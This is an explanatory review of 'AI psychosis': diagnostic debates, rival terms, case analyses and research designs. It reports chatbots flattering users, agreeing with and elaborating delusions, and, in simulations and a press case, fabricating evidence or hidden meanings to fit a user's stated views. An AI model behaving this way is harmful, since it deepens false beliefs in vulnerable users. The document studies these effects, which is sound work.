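Grandiose beliefs appeared in 60 reports and persecutory ones in 40, whereas studies of delusions about technology have usually found more persecutory beliefs. Morrin and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery might explain this. However, almost all of the difference comes from relatives and friends, who described grandiose beliefs in 41 cases and persecutory ones in 23. Users reported the two about equally often (19 and 17 cases). Users may not recognise their own grandiosity, or families may be more likely to report a relative who announces a world-saving discovery than one who has quietly become suspicious.

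Only 55 of the 185 accounts mention a health professional, and 39 mention a hospital admission. The true numbers could be higher, since the form for relatives and friends had a question about hospital care but none about other care. But if many of the people in the other accounts never saw a doctor, even a perfect search of medical records would miss them.

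## Whether AI psychosis should become a diagnosis

Ms. A, the Danish student and the man in London all received diagnoses that were in the manuals before ChatGPT existed. Some psychiatrists think patients like them may need a diagnosis of their own. Others think a new one would be premature, or would group together people who have different illnesses.

### Where the APA and WHO stand

Neither the DSM nor the ICD lists AI psychosis, even provisionally, and neither the American Psychiatric Association (APA) nor WHO appears to have announced a proposal to add it. The APA could have rejected a proposal early without the public knowing, because it posts proposals for comment only if its committee finds the evidence sufficient.

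The APA's newspaper, Psychiatric News, has used the term less cautiously. In October 2025, it ran a special report by Adrian Preda, "AI-Induced Psychosis: A New Frontier in Mental Health". A year later, it described the Vanderbilt patients as having "AI-induced psychosis", though that study had not shown that chatbots induced their psychosis. Neither article is an official position. *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) is not one either, as it comes from the American Psychological Association, a different organisation with the same initials that does not control the DSM.

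More than 30 experts discussed AI and mental health at a WHO-supported online workshop in January 2026. According to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), they recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. Their other recommendations were about monitoring AI products and designing them with patients and specialists, and they did not recommend a new diagnosis.

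### What a diagnosis would be for

Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for recognition in detail, though they do not say the question is settled. They argue that clinicians would be more likely to ask about chatbots if the pattern had a recognised name. The Danish student's doctors might then have followed up the mention of ChatGPT in the emergency department.

Doctors can ask about chatbot use without a new diagnosis, just as they ask new patients about sleep and alcohol whatever the diagnosis turns out to be. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend taking a "technological history" whether or not the diagnostic manuals change. Like the AWARE questions, it covers attachment to the chatbot and effects on daily life. It also covers whether the patient uses voice or text, late-night use, and what happens when the patient stops. With consent, the doctor could also read the conversations.

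Another argument for a diagnosis is that shared criteria would let researchers compare their results. Researchers do need an agreed definition, but they can write one without the APA or WHO, as the Vanderbilt team did for its own study. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists, AI researchers and affected people agree on one through a Delphi process, the method used to rate the gaming criteria. The DSM's section for further study could then give the definition some official standing. Adding it there early carries a risk, because researchers built questionnaires around the nine criteria for internet gaming disorder before anyone had established that they were the right ones.

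With a diagnosis, health authorities could also track harms more easily. Au Yeung and colleagues compare this to the monitoring of medicines, in which doctors report suspected side effects. That comparison partly weakens the argument for a diagnosis, because doctors can report that a patient developed a rash after taking a new drug without first defining the rash as a new disease.

Au Yeung and colleagues think the greatest benefit of recognising the harm, "even if not a formal diagnosis", may be pressure on AI developers and regulators. That pressure had begun by December 2025, when American state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The condition was in neither diagnostic manual at the time.

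Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, oppose a new diagnosis but accept that the popular term is politically useful while regulation is weak. However, they doubt its effect lasts. After public complaints about flattery, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable, then made it friendlier again within weeks when users found it cold.

Only a few of the benefits depend on a formal diagnosis. A diagnostic code would let researchers find patients in hospital databases without reading every note, and it might persuade insurers and sceptical doctors to take these patients seriously. Both matter, but doctors could get much of the same benefit without declaring a new illness if they recorded an ordinary diagnosis and added a code for chatbot use as a contributing circumstance.

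### Many delusions and few other symptoms

Au Yeung and colleagues also argue that the illness itself often looks different from long-term psychotic disorders. They compared reported cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis in both manuals:

| Standard symptom | What the reported cases describe |
|---|---|
| Delusions | Very common, often that the AI is conscious, has special knowledge or loves the user |
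| Hallucinations | Rare, with a few reports during heavy use and lost sleep |
| Disordered thinking | Not prominent, though some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot |
| Disorganised behaviour | Seldom purposeless; users neglect sleep, work and relationships for the chatbot |
| Negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation or emotional expression | Not clearly reported; users withdraw from people but engage intensely with the chatbot |
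| Feeling that an outside force controls one's mind or body | Not reported; some users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions |

This is a summary of news stories and case reports, and its compilers do not offer it as a set of diagnostic criteria. They warn that nobody has checked how common or specific these patterns are.

Even if the pattern is accurate, it mainly separates these cases from schizophrenia. Delusional disorder, which is already in both manuals, also involves delusions with few other symptoms.

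Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, reject the comparison with delusional disorder and see more resemblance to schizophrenia. They point to bizarre delusions, severe disruption of daily life and possible negative symptoms, including social withdrawal. Their point about bizarre delusions is out of date, because the DSM no longer requires the beliefs in delusional disorder to be possible in real life. Disruption is a better reason, since people with delusional disorder often go on functioning fairly well. However, reported cases may overrepresent severe disruption, because someone who keeps working and quietly believes that a chatbot loves her is unlikely to reach a hospital or a newspaper.

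Researchers disagree about negative symptoms because they interpret much the same behaviour differently. A man who stops seeing his friends and talks to a chatbot until dawn has withdrawn from people, but he may still want company. Tong and colleagues count the withdrawal as a possible negative symptom, whereas Au Yeung and colleagues think he has redirected his social life towards the chatbot. A clinician would have to interview him to find out whether he still wants company, and most of the reports do not include an interview.

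The apparent lack of hallucinations may also reflect the sources. Chat logs record beliefs well, but they won't show that someone is hearing voices unless the person mentions it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that the scarcity of hallucinations and disordered thinking helped them decide what the term should cover. If other researchers choose cases on that basis, they will keep finding few hallucinations because of how they chose the cases.

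Ms. A doesn't fit the table very well. Pierre and colleagues report that she arrived at hospital disorganised, speaking rapidly and jumping between ideas. These are common signs of mania, and they would not have been obvious from the chatbot's side of the conversation.

The table omits the most distinctive feature of the cases, which is the chatbot's apparent role in building the delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a chatbot can play this role and a television cannot, and the chat logs of Ms. A and the Danish student support this. But psychiatrists mostly diagnose by symptoms and course, not by how a delusion developed. To base a diagnosis on the chatbot's role, they would need to show that delusions formed this way last longer, respond to different treatment or differ in some other way that matters to patients.

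### Existing diagnoses, cause and stigma

Critics of a new diagnosis say the existing ones are adequate. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the reported cases may be acute and transient psychotic disorder, an ICD-11 diagnosis for a psychosis that starts suddenly and usually passes within weeks. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and it fits poorly with the typical chatbot case, which starts with everyday use and builds up slowly. The Danish student's delusions, for example, grew over weeks rather than suddenly, and his doctors settled on a diagnosis of mania.

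Tong and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution, although they use the term "AI-induced psychosis" themselves. They think the reported cases are probably a mixture of:

- psychotic illnesses in which AI supplies only the subject of the delusions
- psychosis set off by AI-related stress in vulnerable people
- strongly held ideas that a chatbot has reinforced but that are not psychotic
- mania or depression with delusions about AI

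Researchers cannot reliably separate these four groups using existing reports. If all four received one diagnosis, a doctor could infer little from it about treatment. A person with mania may need a mood stabiliser, while someone with an odd but harmless idea may need no medicine.

Psychiatrists already write an account of what set off a patient's illness and what is keeping it going, and this can include a chatbot. The Danish notes suggest that they often leave the chatbot out. Supporters of a new diagnosis can point to this omission, but it is a good argument for better notes and a weaker one for a new disease.

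A separate problem is that the name "AI psychosis" suggests AI is the cause, and "AI-induced psychosis" makes that claim explicit. Nielsen and Osler compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which would present one event in a complicated history as the explanation. The manuals do accept some diagnoses that specify a cause, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, so the objection is to the lack of evidence that AI is the cause, not to specifying a cause.

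Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could make previously healthy people psychotic, clinics would probably see far more cases, given how many people use them. This counts against a large effect but not a rare one, since most cannabis users never become psychotic either. Clinics that don't ask patients about chatbot use also may not notice cases linked to it.

Both sides are mostly guessing about stigma. Nielsen and Osler fear that people with strong attachments to chatbots will avoid telling doctors or relatives in case they are called psychotic. They add that falling in love with a product designed to encourage attachment may be a predictable response, much as people grieve for characters in films. Au Yeung and colleagues share some of these worries, including the risk of looping effects, in which people come to understand their experiences through a label they may have learned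 from a chatbot. But they also think recognition could reassure patients that their experience is real and that others have had it. Nobody appears to have asked patients whether these harms outweigh the reassurance.

A diagnosis limited to psychosis would also miss other harms. Au Yeung and colleagues mention chatbots that confirm a person's distorted view of their weight or give endless reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the Danish records, only 11 of the 38 cases compatible with harm involved delusions. AI psychosis could still be its own diagnosis, since doctors have several for the different effects of alcohol, but counting cases of it would give a poor estimate of the total harm.

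### Rival names

Much of the argument over names is about how much each one assumes. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, prefer "AI-associated delusions", which names the most common symptom and does not imply a cause. It is probably the most accurate name for the published cases, but "associated" could also cover people who have delusions about AI and have never used a chatbot. The Vanderbilt researchers found as many patients like this as patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

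"Psychological destabilisation" is a much broader term. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) thought "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (LLM stands for large language model) might be more precise than "AI psychosis", but they kept the popular term for simplicity. They defined it as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. Nielsen and Osler object that this would include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after using a chatbot but is not psychotic. In the 2026 paper, Au Yeung and a partly different team separated the two ideas, using "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms and "destabilisation" for a spectrum from slight changes in thinking to serious illness. This is clearer, but "destabilisation" is so broad that it is more useful for organising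 research than for diagnosing anyone.

Tong and colleagues keep the term "AI-induced psychosis" but say that they do not mean "induced" causally. However, they also prefer the term for its "greater etiological precision", and etiology means cause, so readers could reasonably take "induced" to mean "caused".

Other writers keep the popular term but deny that it names a disorder. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a description. They use the stress-vulnerability model to treat chatbots as a new source of stress that is available all day, can disturb sleep and may replace people who would have disagreed with the user. This approach requires no change to the diagnostic manuals. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, want researchers to study the problem and companies to reduce the harm now, whether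 or not it ever becomes a diagnosis.

The four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed (catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object) avoid the need for a single name. Torous complained to the Harvard Gazette that any case involving AI now gets called AI psychosis, which obscures the cases in which AI may really have induced psychosis. He would prefer doctors to ask whether AI was the catalyst in a particular case. That is a better question than whether a patient "has AI psychosis", although doctors often won't be able to answer it.

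Nielsen and Osler think most of these proposals focus too much on beliefs. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how experience is structured, and propose the term "existential drift". Other people normally help keep someone's sense of reality stable, because they see the same world from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot can seem to do this while adapting to whatever the user writes. Over time the user may feel in touch with a shared world while living in an increasingly private one.

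Existential drift doesn't have to involve delusions or psychosis, so it isn't a candidate diagnosis. If it happens, it might explain why some users seem changed before they say anything clearly false. But the idea is based on philosophical argument and other people's case reports, and no test yet distinguishes it from ordinary enthusiasm.

### Folie à deux with a machine

In *folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic description, it starts with a psychotic person and spreads to a close companion who is not psychotic. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, which makes the user more certain. The user's next message is more suspicious, and because the chatbot bases its replies on the whole conversation,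 its answer becomes more suspicious too.

Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a user and a chatbot can increase each other's paranoia, using 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot for ten turns. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six instructions, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that this loop can occur in text, but no human took part, and some of the chatbots had been told to reinforce paranoia.

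Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues anticipated this objection and say they use words such as "belief" and "delusion" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays. It is also hard in practice to tell whether a delusion came from the user or the chatbot. Ms. A asked about her brother before ChatGPT listed the traces he had left online, so the delusion seems more likely to have come from her. Hudon and Stip, who write of a "digital folie à deux", likewise describe the AI as a passive partner.

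Whether the delusion started with the chatbot or the user could affect treatment. Doctors have traditionally treated shared delusions by separating the two people, in the hope that the one who adopted the delusion would recover. Taking away the chatbot should therefore help the user a good deal if the chatbot was the source. If the delusion started with the user, it may persist, although the chatbot would no longer be there to elaborate it.

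Folie à deux is a precedent against creating a new diagnosis. The DSM and ICD used to give it its own entry, under names such as "shared psychotic disorder", but DSM-5 and ICD-11 no longer list it separately. A delusion that another person helped to create now falls under a more general diagnosis, and it is hard to see why one that a chatbot helped to create should be treated differently.

### Ms. A and the substance-induced criteria

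The obvious model for a diagnosis of chatbot-induced psychosis is substance-induced psychosis, for which the DSM has five criteria. A psychiatrist could replace "substance" with "chatbot" in those criteria and apply them to Ms. A's first episode.

She easily meets criterion A, which requires delusions or hallucinations, because she believed that she could communicate with her dead brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

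Criterion B starts with timing. Chatbots have no clear equivalent of intoxication, but PsychDB's *Substance/Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder* also allows for exposure to a medicine. Ms. A had been exposed to the chatbot, since she went into hospital hours after a night of messages. As with cannabis, though, any daily user who became psychotic would pass this test. It also isn't certain that her chatbot use came before her psychosis. She was already short of sleep when she began using it, and she may have started looking because she already thought her brother had left something for her to find.

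Criterion B also requires that the agent be capable of producing the symptoms, and the attempt fails on this requirement. The wording in MSD Manuals is stricter, requiring that the substance be *known* to be capable of causing the disorder. With cannabis, a doctor can rely on the trial in which THC produced psychotic symptoms in healthy volunteers. Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots can produce such symptoms, so a doctor could make the diagnosis only by assuming that they can, however suggestive the chat log. Citing Ms. A as proof would be circular, because her diagnosis would depend on the same assumption.

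Dropping the capability requirement would leave little besides timing, and then a week of heavy television watching could qualify as a cause.

"Chatbot" is also a much looser category than THC. Ms. A used two models and found the second harder to steer. Proof that one model could produce delusions under one set of instructions would not show whether another could. Keshavan, in *Substance- or Medication-Induced Psychotic Disorder*, attributes the symptoms to the "direct effects of a substance", whereas a chatbot acts through what the user reads, or by keeping her awake. If lost sleep was the main cause, playing a video game all night might have had the same effect.

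Her medicine would meet this part of the criteria more easily than the chatbot would. Keshavan lists amphetamines, which are stimulants like her methylphenidate, among the substances that can cause psychosis. The criteria could therefore lead a doctor to suspect the methylphenidate before the chatbot, even though she was already taking it when she fell ill.

Under Criterion C, symptoms count as induced only if an independent psychotic disorder doesn't explain them better. Her delusions cleared within a week, which suggests that they were induced, but her medicines had also changed. Her relapse three months later is harder to classify. She was using ChatGPT again, but it did little to encourage the new delusions. If any use counts as exposure, this was a second induced episode. If only encouragement counts, the relapse is evidence of an independent illness, which casts doubt on the chatbot's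 role in the first episode too. The problem doesn't arise with cannabis, because using it is the exposure.

The case meets the last two criteria. Pierre and colleagues do not report delirium, which would rule out the diagnosis under criterion D, and an emergency admission indicates more than enough impairment for criterion E.

Pierre and colleagues think the patient's symptoms would fit either brief psychotic disorder or mania with psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. A doctor can diagnose either without deciding what the chatbot contributed.

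## What evidence would separate cause from content

Ms. A's case could not meet the substance-induced criteria because nobody has shown that chatbots can produce psychotic symptoms. More case reports alone won't establish this, but researchers can test theories of the chatbot's role because the theories make different predictions.

### Five hypotheses

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, told UCSF, his university in San Francisco, about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom and do not cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a sign that someone is falling ill. Sarma thinks it might also make people ill who had no predisposition, or make people who were going to fall ill anyway do so sooner or more severely. With the older view that technology only supplies the subject of a delusion, this gives five hypotheses:

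| Hypothesis | People who ever become psychotic | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause new illness | More | Some patients have little family history or other vulnerability |
| Chatbots bring illness forward | Same number | First episodes come at younger ages |
| Chatbots worsen or prolong illness | Same number | Episodes last longer or recur more often, and ease when use stops |
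| Chatbots supply only the content | Same number | More delusions are about AI and fewer are about other things |
| Chatbots attract people already falling ill | Same number | Heavy use begins after the first symptoms |

Several of these could be true at once, even in one patient. A man in the early stage of mania might start talking to a chatbot at 3 a.m. because he can't sleep, and then stay ill longer because the chatbot praises his plans.

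The last hypothesis, reverse causation, is the hardest to exclude. The hospital record studies, including the one by Bergson and colleagues, and the survey of at-risk young adults are as consistent with it as with a causal explanation.

A rise in cases in the first year after chatbots arrive also cannot show whether they caused new illness or made illness start earlier. Suppose a town had 27 first episodes of psychosis each year before chatbots arrived. If chatbots make nine more people ill every year, the count rises to 36 and stays there. If they instead bring forward nine of the next year's cases each year, the count rises to 36 in the first year and then returns to 27, because each later year gains nine cases from the year after but loses nine to the year before.

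### How many cases would coincide by chance

Some people will become psychotic while using chatbots whatever chatbots do. In studies published between 2002 and 2017, the pooled rate of new psychotic disorders was 26.6 per 100,000 adults a year. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by the time of Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*. If those users fell ill at the ordinary rate, the number of first episodes among them in a year would be:

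800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000

That is about 4,100 a week. The pooled rate's confidence interval gives a range of 176,000 to 254,000 a year, but the real uncertainty is larger. Most of the studies came from Europe, and the best estimates for schizophrenia alone run from 3 to 80 per 100,000 (Hogerzeil, 2021). Young adults also have higher rates than older ones, so the total depends on the ages of ChatGPT's users.

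The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of "AI psychosis" or delusional spiralling by late 2025. About that many ChatGPT users would have a first psychotic episode every half day by coincidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of those people would have used ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes. But even if only one user in a hundred chatted intensively, about 2,100 intensive users a year would have a first episode by coincidence.

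A count of cases is therefore nearly useless as evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. A background this large can also hide a real effect, so the calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they made one extra person ill for every 100,000 users each year, there would be 8,000 more patients, but the total would rise by less than 4%. The calculation also doesn't apply to individual cases such as the Danish student's, where the evidence is in what the chatbot wrote and when.

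### A rise that began before chatbots

Psychosis was already becoming more common among young people in some places. In Ontario, the yearly rate of new diagnoses at ages 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, while rates at ages 21 to 50 were stable or fell, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026). University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that the rate in the younger group rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000, an average increase of about 1.8% a year. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of the period, so it cannot explain most of the rise.

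The Ontario data also show how researchers could tell additional cases of psychosis from cases that only began earlier. If psychosis had only begun earlier, more people would have had a diagnosis by age 20 but no more by age 30. Compared with people born in 1975 to 1979, those born in 1990 to 1994 were 74.1% more likely to have a diagnosis by 20 and 37.5% more likely by 30. Earlier diagnosis may therefore explain some of the increase, but not all of it. Better detection could account for part of both figures. Daniel Myran, who led this study and the Ontario work on cannabis, said in Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026) that substance use was a leading possible explanation.

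Finland saw a similar increase. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* reports that 1.01% of a group born in 1966 had a psychotic disorder by age 27, compared with 1.90% of a group born in 1986. The younger group reached 27 about a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

A study that simply compared teenagers before and after ChatGPT's release would probably find more psychosis afterwards even if chatbots had no effect. In Ontario, the rate was already rising by an average of more than one case per 100,000 teenagers each year.

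### What 390,447 messages show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people to find out whether chatbots influence delusions or just echo them. Trying to make people delusional in an experiment would be unethical, so they looked for a statistical pattern called Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, since a falling barometer Granger-causes rain without making it rain.

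An AI program first labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then modelled the chance that a user's next message would do so:

log-odds = baseline + β₁ × (user's past delusional messages) + β₂ × (chatbot's past delusional messages)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each β measures the strength of an influence. The quantities in brackets are running totals that give older messages less weight. After *t* turns, a message keeps a fraction e^(−λt) of its original weight, where λ is the decay rate. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the totals build up.

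For a typical participant, the baseline was −2.98, so about 5% of messages would be delusional with no earlier influence. A delusional chatbot message (β₂ = 1.25) raises this to about 15% at full strength. With a decay rate of 0.86, its influence one turn later is 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or about 0.53, and the chance drops to about 8%.

Mehta and colleagues also modelled the chatbot's messages, which gave four influences in all:

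| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest cumulatively, raising the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold in about a quarter of its messages. Mehta and colleagues think this happens because the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already written. If they are right, a chatbot that flattered users less could still keep a delusion going, and starting a fresh conversation might help interrupt it.

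The statistical model fitted significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). That counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed what users already believed. However, with this many messages, even a small improvement in fit would be statistically significant. Including the chatbot's influence improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by only about 1%.

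The labels could also have created some of the apparent influence. Suppose a user asks whether a flickering light might mean something, the chatbot calls it a sign, and the user replies, "I knew it." The program might label only the last two messages as delusional, making it seem that the chatbot introduced the idea when the user did. The program also read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so it could label a reply as short as "yes, exactly" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. About a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional were not delusional according to the majority of human raters.

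The sample is an even greater problem for any wider conclusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people. Some answered a call for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the sample includes nobody who voiced an odd idea, got an agreeable answer and soon forgot about it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, so the logs also offer little contrast between flattering and unflattering chatbots.

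The study supports the view that chatbots can help sustain delusional conversations. It can't show whether the 19 people would have stayed well without chatbots or been just as delusional.

### Rational users and false beliefs

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flattery could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for updating a belief on new evidence. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, chosen with a probability that matches her current belief, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence.

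Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Because the user believes that the chatbot is impartial, each reply multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs twelve more replies for it than against it, since:

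1.5¹² ≈ 130

The odds at 99% certainty are 99 to 1, and eleven replies would give only about 86 to 1.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. This happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and to half of the users when every reply was. A user who leaned slightly towards the false claim early on was more likely to voice it, and the sycophantic chatbot then gave them more evidence for it.

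Two remedies only reduced the problem. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still misled some users by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them did better, but moderate flattery still misled some because it was hard to detect. Something similar may happen to real users. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept using it.

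The simulation shows that sycophancy is enough to produce confident false beliefs in simulated users who have no other source of information, such as friends or newspapers. Unlike people with delusions, these users would change their minds if the evidence changed. They also don't differ in vulnerability, so the simulation can't explain why so few real users become psychotic.

An experiment with real people found part of the same effect. In Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 participants tried to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people naturally guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from a chatbot. The researchers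 assigned them to chatbots that chose examples in different ways:

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another version praised participants but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and its discovery rate was 11.8%. The choice of evidence may therefore matter more than flattering language, though the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

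This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make people surer of a wrong idea. However, the idea was a guessed rule about even numbers, and a typical participant spent about five minutes on the study. Participants had little reason to care about the rule, lose sleep over it or hide it from relatives. A larger share of the random group (16.1%) than of the confirming group (1.8%) also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which could have affected the comparison.

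### The amplification spiral

Sycophancy may be only part of the process. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin propose an "amplification spiral" in which sycophancy works together with two other features of chatbots:

- **Linguistic alignment.** The chatbot picks up the user's words and style, which may increase trust.
- **Hyperpersonalised generation.** It builds new material from the user's own history and ideas.

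It matters whether a chatbot only agrees with a user or also adds new material. In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt for Chinese food. It agreed that the receipt needed analysis, but it also claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which agreement alone would not have supplied.

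Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis and say that no reported case has shown that a chatbot caused a delusion. They think that in someone already prone to psychosis, the spiral could act on a tendency to jump to conclusions, while in someone previously healthy, it may be more like the way people come to accept conspiracy theories or a cult's beliefs.

Each feature has some evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that the three reinforce one another. Researchers could test this with eight versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of features switched on or off (2 × 2 × 2). If the features reinforce one another, the version with all three should strengthen false beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Tests with simulated users could help researchers choose the versions, but they would need human participants to measure whether people's beliefs change.

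### Following people from before they fall ill

A cohort study would recruit people without psychosis, record their risk factors, and follow them for years. The Finnish studies are a useful model because they recorded parents' psychosis and other early risk factors long before anyone fell ill. A chatbot study would also record earlier unusual experiences, drug use, sleep and loneliness, and measure chatbot use repeatedly.

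If heavy chatbot users developed psychosis more often than light users who had the same risks at the start, that would suggest chatbots are a cause. If chatbots supplied only the content, both groups would develop psychosis equally often, but the heavy users would have more delusions about AI. To tell whether chatbots caused additional cases or only brought forward cases that would have occurred anyway, researchers would have to follow both groups long enough for the light users to catch up.

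At the ordinary rate, 10,000 adults followed for five years would produce about 13 first episodes, far too few to compare groups. The Finnish cohort born in 1986 had roughly 180 cases among 9,432 people over 27 years. Researchers could get results sooner by recruiting people at high risk, but would then learn little about users with no known vulnerability.

Reverse causation is still the main bias, because a person may turn to a chatbot in the first uneasy months of an illness that no questionnaire has detected. Ignoring chatbot use in the year or two before diagnosis would reduce the problem, as Swedish researchers did by using gaps between cannabis abuse and schizophrenia, but it would also discard any effect that develops within weeks. Researchers also have an ethical duty to help a participant they see becoming psychotic, and successful help would prevent some of the cases they are trying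 to count.

### Linking chat logs to health records

UCSF and Stanford University have planned one of the first studies to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The records would show who was already ill and who later went into hospital.

The most convincing evidence that a chatbot caused an illness would be a long stretch of ordinary use, then a reply that introduced or developed a false idea, and only then the first signs of illness. Patients whose chatbots encouraged their beliefs should also do worse than equally ill patients whose chatbots questioned them. If chatbots only shape what delusions are about, both groups should spend the same number of days in hospital.

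Chatbots respond to what patients write, so a man who insists on his delusion for six hours may draw more agreement than a man who mentions his once. He may also be more seriously ill, in which case the agreement would look harmful even if it had no effect. People who are suspicious of surveillance are also unlikely to hand over their chat logs, so the study could miss many persecutory delusions.

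Consent is difficult because a patient may be too ill to give valid consent, and the chat logs may contain secrets about relatives who have not consented. Researchers also need a plan for what to do if they read a recent threat of suicide. One of the 19 people in Moore's study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

### Comparing a patient with the same patient earlier

In a case-crossover study, each patient acts as their own comparison. Researchers might check whether someone had an all-night chatbot session in the week before psychosis began, and then check an ordinary week two months earlier. Suppose that 45 patients had such a session only in the week before they fell ill, and 15 had one only in the earlier week. Patients who had a session in both weeks or neither don't affect the calculation, and the odds ratio is:

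45 / 15 = 3

Genes, childhood and family history cannot explain this result, because they were the same in both weeks. But sleeplessness and racing thoughts can start before the heavy chatbot use and lead to it, so this design is especially vulnerable to reverse causation. Chatbot use has also been growing, which makes everyone's use look heavier in later weeks.

The result would be more persuasive if chatbot use rose before any sign of poor sleep or suspicion, and rose more than gaming or watching videos. If every late-night activity increased together, insomnia would be the simpler explanation. Even a persuasive result would point only to a trigger and could not show whether the patient would have fallen ill later anyway. The method also suits sudden effects better than the slow build-up of the Danish student's delusions.

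The study would expose nobody to a new risk, but it would ask patients to give researchers a detailed record of some of the worst days of their lives. Interviewers would need to wait until patients were well enough to consent, and to avoid suggesting that the chatbot was to blame.

### Comparing siblings

Siblings share much of their upbringing and on average half of their genetic variation. If heavy chatbot users become psychotic more often than their siblings who use chatbots lightly, family background is less likely to explain the difference. Comparing identical twins would be a stricter test. If the difference seen between unrelated people disappeared within families, shared background would probably account for it, and the case for chatbots as a cause would weaken.

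Comparing siblings still leaves some confounding, because the one who talks to a chatbot all night may be lonelier, have lost a job or already be falling ill. Errors in measuring chatbot use also distort the results more than they would in a comparison of unrelated people, since siblings often have similar habits and the real difference in their use may be small.

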